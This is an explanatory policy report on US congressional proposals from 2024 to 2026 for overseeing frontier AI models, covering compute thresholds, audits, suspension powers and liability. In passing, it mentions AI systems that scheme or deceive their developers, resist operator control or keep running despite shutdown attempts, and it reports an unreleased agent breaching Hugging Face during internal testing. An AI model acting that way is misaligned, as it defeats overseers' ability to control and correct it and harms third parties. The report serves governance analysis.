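Several proposals concern liability. In July 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill on consumers' data rights and the use of pirated works in training (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, 2025). In September 2025, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill that would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue over defects (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). In September 2026, Hawley proposed making companies liable for AI agents that they design recklessly, with criminal charges in some cases (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

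Licensing made the least progress. When the two senators took up frontier models again in 2025, their bill directed the Energy Department only to recommend licensing requirements to Congress.

### The Romney framework

On 16 April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) and Angus King (I-Maine) sent a much narrower plan to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. Their framework dealt only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and left out privacy, discrimination and consumer protection. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the announcement from Senator Reed's office, said the framework applied only to models "still yet to be developed".

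The senators' *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the copy in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents. A model also had to be either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the compute threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order and said the government should re-evaluate it regularly.

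Because a model had to pass both tests, the framework would in practice have covered little besides large general-purpose models, and would have missed most specialised biology models. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general one, but the senators did not adopt it. EvolutionaryScale reported in 2024 that training its protein model ESM3 took about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the senators' threshold.

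Duties would have applied at three stages, starting with hardware. Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing power for AI development would have had to report big purchases or heavy use to the oversight body and vet their customers, especially foreign ones.

A company would have to notify the oversight body before starting a training run. During development, it would also have to build in safeguards against the four risks and meet cybersecurity standards to prevent theft or leaks of the model.

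Before deploying a model, the developer would undergo an evaluation and obtain a licence. The evaluation would consider only whether the safeguards against the four risks were sufficient. Licences would come in tiers. A low-risk model could be licensed for open-source release, which lets anyone download it, while the developer of a riskier model might be allowed to offer it only to vetted customers. A regulator could therefore restrict a model without banning it. This would matter most for open-source releases, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

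The senators left the choice of oversight body to Congress and offered four options:

- a new body that coordinates existing agencies, modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks;
- the Commerce Department, through BIS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards;
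- the Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with supercomputers and nuclear secrets;
- a new agency.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI that humans could not control, welcomed the plan but thought its list of risks was too short. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that a highly autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even if its users meant well. The senators' four risks all concerned dangerous uses of AI, so an evaluation limited to them could have approved a model that resisted its operators' control.

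### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

On 19 December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024). They chose the Commerce Department, where the bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office led by a Senate-confirmed official. The bill would authorise $50 million for the office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules.

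The bill kept the 10^26 threshold and added radiological threats to the list of risks. It dropped the licence and the duty to notify the government before training. A developer would instead have gone through these steps:

1. While building the model, it follows the office's standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful outputs. It also follows federal cybersecurity standards, and it reports on both.
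2. Before release, it tests the model with an evaluation that the office has designed, and sends in the results with a written notice.
3. The office may then open a review, which it must finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. Officials compare the results with a standard rubric and decide whether the safeguards are sufficient.
4. If the model still poses chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security, the office may prohibit its deployment. It must explain why, and the developer can ask for another review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary.

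The evaluation would measure a model against "baseline risk", meaning what a person could do without it. A model would add little risk by giving a user information about a pathogen that was also available in a library, but helping the user solve problems that had previously required a trained virologist would count against it. This comparison is sensible, but the result would depend heavily on what officials assumed about the user's skill and other sources of help.

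The summary in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, describes the bill as providing a "presumption of approval". The bill does not use that phrase, but its procedure has a similar effect. The bill's review office does not have to review a model, and if it does nothing, the developer needs no permission. Official delay would therefore generally let a model onto the market, whereas under a licensing system it would keep the model off.

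The bill also did not expressly forbid a developer to release a model during the 90-day review, because it banned deployment only after the office had prohibited it. The Commerce Department could have closed this gap by regulation, since the bill allowed it to set timelines. Without such a rule, a developer could have given notice and published an open-source model the next day, too soon for a prohibition to stop the release.

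Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison, and other violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

The bill would also require owners of the largest data centres to report their names and locations. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have to collect foreign customers' names and internet addresses, identify the customers' real owners and find out where they would use the product. They would also have to report transactions that could threaten national security. Romney's group put the supervision of chip buyers and models in the same bill, while the six export bills and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 later treated them separately.

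The bill had no realistic chance of passing. Romney had announced in September 2023 that he would not seek re-election, and he introduced the bill 15 days before his term and that Congress both ended on 3 January 2025, when all unfinished bills expired. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a tracking page from the American Institute of Physics, lists no action after the bill's introduction. Romney said he hoped the bill would be "a starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming administration. His four co-sponsors remained in the Senate and could have reintroduced it, but the proposal had lost its leading Republican just as Republicans took control of the chamber.

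### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 29 September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to establish a testing programme for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the programme needed, which could include the model's code, training data and weights.

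No developer could deploy a covered model, even as an open-source release, without meeting these duties. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million per day, the same figure the Romney bill set as a maximum. At the minimum, a year of fines would total $365 million, a modest cost for the largest AI companies, so the effect would depend on how far above the minimum a court was willing to go.

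The department would offer classified tests, try to break each model's safeguards as a skilled attacker would, and give the developer a formal report. It would look for signs of many kinds of "adverse AI incident":

- loss of control;
- use as a weapon by an adversary;
- threats to critical infrastructure;
- "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who run it;
- significant harm to civil liberties, competition or the labour market.

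This list addresses MIRI's objection to the Romney framework, but some of its definitions are very broad. "Loss of control" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would literally apply to a chatbot that gave a long answer when a user asked for a short one. The department would need a narrower working definition to collect useful data.

The tests are meant to inform Congress, and a model would not have to pass them. The bill would give the department no power to stop a developer from releasing a model, even if the department found that the model could help to build a weapon. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including standards, certification and licensing requirements, and it would update the plan every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

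Critics thought the bill gave the department more regulatory power than its authors described. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a regulatory blog, conceded that the bill gives the department no formal oversight powers, but called the combination of compulsory disclosure and fines a "de facto regulatory scheme". That description is reasonable because the bill puts no time limit on testing and provides no appeal, so officials could delay a release by asking for more material and treating the developer as non-compliant until it arrived. The post also notes that the bill provides no new money, which could cause delays even if officials did not want to obstruct.

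The bill tells the department to develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", if such a system seems likely to arise. Congress would have to pass another law to carry out any of these options. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, therefore goes too far when it claims that the department could nationalise a company's technology.

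MIRI, by contrast, called the bill a great first step but objected in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that developers would not have to disclose anything before they trained a model or used it internally. The bill gives the department slightly more power than this implies. A company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to begin a training run, so officials could request information about an unfinished model if they knew it existed.

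A later incident supported MIRI's argument. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The breach began during an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Neither the bill's bar on deployment nor the review in the Romney bill would have applied to that model.

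The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. The bill had seen no further action by June 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegisLetter (*S. 2938*). Its sponsors were still asking for a vote that September, Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, at the speed of 10^15 operations a second and the 40% utilisation assumed earlier:

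100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $140 million. Only a few companies could afford that when Biden signed his order in 2023, so the threshold appealed to legislators who wanted to avoid regulating start-ups and universities. Faster chips shorten the run. With 100,000 Nvidia B200s, at 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second each, it would take about 13 days.

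The Romney bill's reporting threshold for data centres was almost exactly the capacity of this cluster. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, which is what 100,000 chips at 10^15 each provide. But the bill did not specify the precision of those operations. Measured at 8 bits rather than 16, a data centre with only 50,000 H100s could also have qualified. The export rules avoid this ambiguity by using total processing performance.

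Developers can estimate the total before they begin. For most language models, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with one trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only the parameters used count. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. In 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal gave GPT-4 as an example of a model whose developer should need a license, but by that estimate their 2025 bill would not cover it.

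### The case against compute thresholds

Critics argue that training compute is a poor and worsening guide to what a model can do. Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon cover the wrong models.

Fixed compute thresholds become outdated largely because training becomes more efficient. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer at the time of the Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025 could have matched a 10^26-operation model from October 2023, the month of Biden's order, with roughly an eighth of the compute. The estimate is an average with a wide margin of error, but even a much slower rate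 would undermine a fixed threshold within a few years.

For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula above gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or one thirtieth of the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained further in reasoning, which came close to OpenAI's best publicly available model on several mathematics and programming tests. If an American company had built R1, neither Senate bill would have applied to it.

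Developers once used nearly all their computing power for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They now use much more of it for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and for letting a finished model work longer on each question. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its earlier and generally weaker model GPT-4.5, because it had found better returns from reinforcement learning.

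The bills only partly address this shift. Reinforcement learning is a form of training, so it should count towards the 10^26 operations, although neither bill specifies this. Computing used to answer questions does not count. The Risk Evaluation Act's definition of "computing power" includes the resources used to run a model, but its threshold applies only to the power used to train one. A model just below the threshold could therefore be exempt even if extra time on each problem made it more capable than covered models. Neither bill mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability with less compute.

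Defenders reply that the threshold is only a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, researchers on AI governance, argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and should base any restrictions on other evidence, such as tests of what the model can do. Compute suits initial screening because a developer can calculate it before training, and outsiders can check the figure against the number of chips and the length of the run. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained.

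The Senate proposals mostly follow this advice. Under the Romney bill, crossing the threshold would have led to an evaluation, and only the results could have justified a ban. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, crossing it leads to testing. If a model crosses the threshold but proves harmless, the developer loses some time and money, and the government can let the release proceed.

The reply is weaker for models below the threshold, since officials would never test them. Defenders can say that new abilities usually appear first in the largest models, so the filter would at least reveal a danger before smaller models acquired it. But neither bill would let the government act on that warning when a smaller model caught up. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model only a few months after OpenAI's first.

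Lowering the threshold as training became more efficient could reduce the problem, but neither bill would let a regulator do so alone. Under the Romney bill, the Commerce Secretary would have sent Congress any recommended changes at least every two years. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. These provisions prevent an agency from expanding its own authority to cover small developers, but they also leave the threshold fixed whenever Congress is deadlocked. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give BIS more freedom to change its chip limits.

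A threshold could also apply to the company, so that a law covers all the models of any developer that has trained one above 10^26 operations. Such a developer probably has the staff and chips to build other dangerous models with less compute. Some sponsors have since moved partway in that direction by adding financial tests. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 combines a training cost of more than $100 million with at least $500 million in revenue from the system, Broadband Breakfast reported.

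## What did the frontier-model bills of 2026 propose?

The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed frontier-model bill of 2026, would let developers release models without prior government approval, but would require licensed private assessors to review the largest companies' safety work. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Other proposals that year relied on a legal duty of care, compulsory shutdown systems, or lawsuits after an AI system had caused harm.

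House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The FRONTIER Act developed from a discussion draft that its sponsors had released in June. In September, three senators were negotiating a separate bill but had published no text. Senator Josh Hawley announced a plan that month for liability over AI agents.

### The June discussion draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026 and asked for comments before introducing it. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research.

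The main safety duties in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would apply to companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among them. Each would have to publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for identifying catastrophic risks, protecting model weights from theft, and deciding whether to release a model or use it internally. A California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish and follow such plans since January 2026. Under the draft, a company that broke its own plan would also be breaking federal law and could be fined up to $1 million a day.

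The company would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* defines the IVO's work as a single review of whether the company complied with the law and whether its framework was good enough. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) put the interval between audits at six months.

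The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already works with developers voluntarily, would license the IVOs. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The draft would also protect employees who report violations. The summary lists fines and injunctions but no emergency power to halt a dangerous model.

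For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. Broadband Breakfast reported that the transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years, but in the summary the time limit applies only to the override. If the summary is right, developers would still have had federal duties after the override ended.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors then split the draft so each part could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The safety part became the FRONTIER Act, with several large changes.

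### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The same six members introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations but expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The earlier Senate bills left unclear whether those later stages counted. Read literally, the definition could cover a start-up that modifies another company's very large open-source model, because the original run counts towards the total.

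The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Companies in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of those below.

| Tier | Size, with affiliates, over the previous 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; undergo an annual audit; register |
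| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A laboratory with rich investors but no products would stay in the bottom tier, even if it spent $20 billion and used a powerful model for its own research. The June draft also relied on revenue, so it had the same weakness. Subsidiaries of large companies could not avoid the higher tiers as easily, because the bill counts their affiliates' revenue.

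A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration statement on file, and the penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day. The statement covers only ownership, addresses and contacts. Registration is something like a licence, but the bill gives officials no safety grounds for rejecting a statement.

The Commerce Secretary would appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this restriction. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware when setting the thresholds, but better algorithms are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold, which the Under Secretary could not do.

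The post's title refers to another weakness, which is that the bill authorises no money for the new Under Secretary's office. The bill creates the position in a definition, then gives the Under Secretary 180 days to finish three major sets of rules, along with responsibility for licensing and incident reports. It also omits the June draft's funding for CAISI, and registration fees would pay only for running the register. Congress could fund the office separately, but until it did, the Commerce Department would have to find staff elsewhere.

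### What developers would have to report

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of the following:

- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
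- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This is narrower than the list in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, which included harm to jobs, competition and civil liberties. It also leaves out damage that builds up over many small incidents, as when a model helps thousands of criminals steal modest sums. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

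Developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. The June draft allowed 15 days. Such incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control, and a model's deception of its developer if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to contact law enforcement within 24 hours.

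The duty applies to models in internal use. The Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model, would probably have been reportable as a loss of control, whatever the cost of the damage. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so the Under Secretary would need to explain when an agent's misbehaviour is serious enough to report. Large developers would also send a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. These provisions partly address MIRI's complaint that the 2025 bill concentrated on deployment.

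### Auditors and assessors

The FRONTIER Act separates the two parts of the June draft's review. Every large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise and could have no financial interest in the company, but would not need a licence. Only very large developers would also need an IVO to judge whether their frameworks and other precautions were adequate.

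The difference matters because a company can comply fully with a weak plan. If its framework requires one week of testing for biological risks and the company does that testing, the auditor would report compliance, but an IVO could conclude that a week was too short. For middle-tier developers, the main protection against weak plans would be the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks.

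To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests and methods. It would then have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether that response was adequate. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

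A developer could reject the IVO's advice without automatically breaking the law. The bill penalises developers for refusing access or failing to submit required documents, but not for failing to make a recommended change. The Under Secretary's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances, so how strictly the system bound developers would depend in large part on how those rules were written.

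The standard is hard to apply. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of each. An assessor who multiplied size by probability would count a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster as an expected loss of $100 million, so a model expected to produce $1 billion in benefits would pass easily. The bill does not require this arithmetic, and an assessor could give extra weight to mass deaths. Both the probability of a disaster and the value of a new model are also highly uncertain, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

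The developer also chooses its own IVO, which creates a conflict of interest familiar from financial auditing: an IVO that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. The bill's main safeguard is that an IVO can lose its licence if models it has verified lack adequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, would also report each year on the IVOs' independence.

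Another provision would weaken that discipline by barring victims of a catastrophe from suing the IVO that had assessed the model, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Some protection is reasonable, since few assessors could survive a claim for $1 billion in damage and insurers might refuse to cover them. But the bill also protects careless assessors, so the threat of losing a licence would have to be the main deterrent to carelessness.

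### The power to suspend a model

The emergency power is the largest addition to the June draft. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model, its release of the model or its internal use of it. An order could be limited, for example by allowing the developer to serve vetted customers only. It would normally proceed in these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
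2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and must show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order that gives written findings and lasts 90 days.
4. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with new findings on each occasion.

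A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was unlawful or arbitrary. The order would stay in force during the challenge unless the court suspended it. No court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore be delayed up to 45 days by a decision that only the Commerce Department had reviewed.

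Defying an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. The order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This would stop a developer from evading a suspension by distilling the model into a smaller one.

The Secretary could use the power more or less often depending on how "imminent" is interpreted. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because a risk is a probability of harm, a literal reading would count any serious risk that exists today as "present", even if the disaster is unlikely to happen for years. A court would probably expect more urgency, because the bill provides separate procedures for ordinary catastrophic risks. Defining "imminent" by how soon the harm is likely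 to occur would remove the ambiguity.

The provision also limits the executive branch, because any federal restriction on a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk, including one imposed by the president, would have to follow this procedure. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the June draft, had called for legislation to end the government's reliance on legally doubtful powers that Congress had not designed for frontier AI and that gave the affected company no due process. The FRONTIER Act largely addresses that concern, but a president could still use other laws by giving a different reason for acting.

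### State laws and the November revisions

The FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws than the June draft, but the override would have no time limit. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws. State attorneys general could receive federal incident reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

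The word "new" could lead to litigation because it might mean any obligation beyond those in the federal act, or only obligations that states adopt after the act becomes law. The summary supports the broader meaning, since the three laws it lists already exist, but a court would start with the bill's text.

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported that in November Trahan was reworking the bill. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and they did not alter the bill as introduced.

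The additional audits would address a risk that the FRONTIER Act covers only indirectly, mainly through general reports on internal use. A developer may use one model to improve the next for months before releasing either. Audits specific to this work could show how much of the research the AI was doing and whether people were still checking it.

### The Senate's duty of care

In the Senate, the Republican leader John Thune, the Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a different approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised the terms from a Reuters report based mainly on unnamed aides. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer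 could challenge the decision in federal court.

A duty of care requires a company to take sensible precautions but doesn't list them all in advance. If a new kind of attack appeared after the law passed, developers would have to respond to it even though no regulation mentioned it. The drawback is that a developer might not know whether it had done enough until a regulator or court examined its decisions, possibly after a disaster. Government standards could reduce this uncertainty, but detailed standards would make the bill more like ordinary regulation.

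The power to block a release could make the Senate draft stricter than the FRONTIER Act, which allows suspension only for an imminent catastrophic risk, depending on what "unsafe" would mean and who would have to prove it. The senators were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing, whereas the FRONTIER Act relies mainly on private assessors. Government testers would not depend on developers for business, but they would need enough staff and computing power to keep up with the developers.

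A Democratic bill to create an AI Safety Board provides for 45 days of access to a model before its release, half the time the Romney bill of 2024 allowed for a review. Guaranteed access would let testers find problems before the public could use the model. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly assessments might miss such problems if a developer released several models between reports.

### Shutdowns and bans

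Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, the same day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. Lieu and Moran's bill would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend or shut them down, which could include cutting off users' access, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents.

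The two July bills would work well together. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act is of little use if the developer cannot find and stop every copy of its model, and the Kill Switch Act would require companies to prepare to do that. On its own, the Homeland Security power might be used too late, because it applies only after an incident. Even with a shutdown system, a developer could not control copies of an open-source model on other people's computers.

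The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, goes much further. They announced it on 3 September, and Crowell & Moring says they introduced it in both chambers that month. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was in place. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Developers already use AI to speed up their research, so if meeting one criterion were enough, the ban could cover much weaker systems than the bill's title suggests.

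### Liability and standards for AI agents

Hawley's plan concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He argued in September that companies that recklessly design agents and users who recklessly deploy them should pay for the damage. Prosecutors could charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards. Users who knowingly let an agent commit crimes, such as stealing data, would also face charges, MeriTalk reported. Hawley had not said when he would introduce the bill. By mid-November, Crowell & Moring was describing an AI Agent Accountability Act from Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. That bill would let people sue over hacking by agents and appears to have come from the same plan.

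Recklessness is hard to prove because it generally means that someone knew of a serious risk and ignored it. A hospital whose emergency room went offline would need evidence of what the developer knew. Product claims, which Hawley and Durbin's 2025 bill would allow against AI companies, usually depend on whether the product was defective rather than on the maker's state of mind. The newer plan would therefore make some civil cases harder to win, while adding the threat of prosecution. The reports and audits in the FRONTIER Act could help victims prove recklessness by recording the warnings a company had received.

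Liability spares the government from having to predict every danger or approve every precaution. But a developer can pay only what its assets and insurance cover, so lawsuits are less effective against disasters that would bankrupt it. Liability is better suited to crashed hospital systems and stolen data than to the worst risks in the FRONTIER Act's definition.

Two other proposals on agents would rely on standards. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give NIST a year to write standards for finding agents on a company's network and identifying who is behind them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia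 Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents.

The table compares the main proposals. Where it gives no effect on state law, the published accounts mention none.

| Proposal and status | Trigger | Main duty | Enforcer | Sanction | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act: discussion draft, June | A frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue | Follow a published framework and hire a licensed auditor | CAISI; federal and state attorneys general | Up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
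| FRONTIER Act: introduced in July | More than 10^26 operations, with higher tiers by revenue and spending | Publish model reports and report incidents; larger developers also undergo audits | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day or prison for defying an emergency order | Overrides laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no time limit |
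| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill: unpublished draft, September | The most advanced models | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Federal government, with the testing body in dispute | Blocked release, which the company can challenge in court | Overrides state AI laws |
| AI Kill Switch Act: introduced in July | Training cost above $100 million and at least $500 million in revenue from the system | Maintain a means of shutting the system down | Homeland Security Secretary | Shutdown order | – |
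| Hawley's liability plan: announced in September | Reckless design or use of an AI agent | Take reasonable safeguards | Courts and prosecutors | Damages and criminal penalties | – |

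## Which measures became law, and which only advanced?

By 4 December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the main export bills and none of the domestic oversight bills, though the export bills had got much further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved four of the six export bills described earlier, and the full House had passed one of those four. No domestic oversight bill appears to have had a committee vote. Congress had enacted a few smaller measures related to exports, which covered licence reporting, investment in China and BIS's budget.

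A dash in the table means no reported vote on the bill itself. The table leaves out proposals that members never introduced, such as the two Senate frameworks and the discussion draft of June 2026.

| Measure | Introduced | Committee vote | House floor | Senate floor | Outcome by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Export bills* | | | | | |
| ENFORCE Act | May 2024 | 43–3, May 2024 | – | – | Expired January 2025 |
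| Remote Access Security Act | April 2025, after a 2024 version | 51–0, April 2025 | 2024 version passed in September 2024; current bill passed 369–22, January 2026 | – | Pending in the Senate |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | April 2025 | 43–1 on a House whistleblower bill, April 2026 | – | Passed, May 2026 | Pending in the House |
| Chip Security Act | May 2025 | 42–0, March 2026 | – | – | Cleared for the defence bill |
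| GAIN AI Act | 2025 | – | – | Passed as part of the defence bill, 77–20, October 2025 | Dropped from the final defence bill |
| SAFE Chips Act | December 2025 | – | – | – | Pending |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | December 2025 | 42–2, one present, January 2026 | – | – | Cleared for the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | April 2026 | 36–8, April 2026 | – | – | Cleared for the defence bill |
| *Domestic oversight bills* | | | | | |
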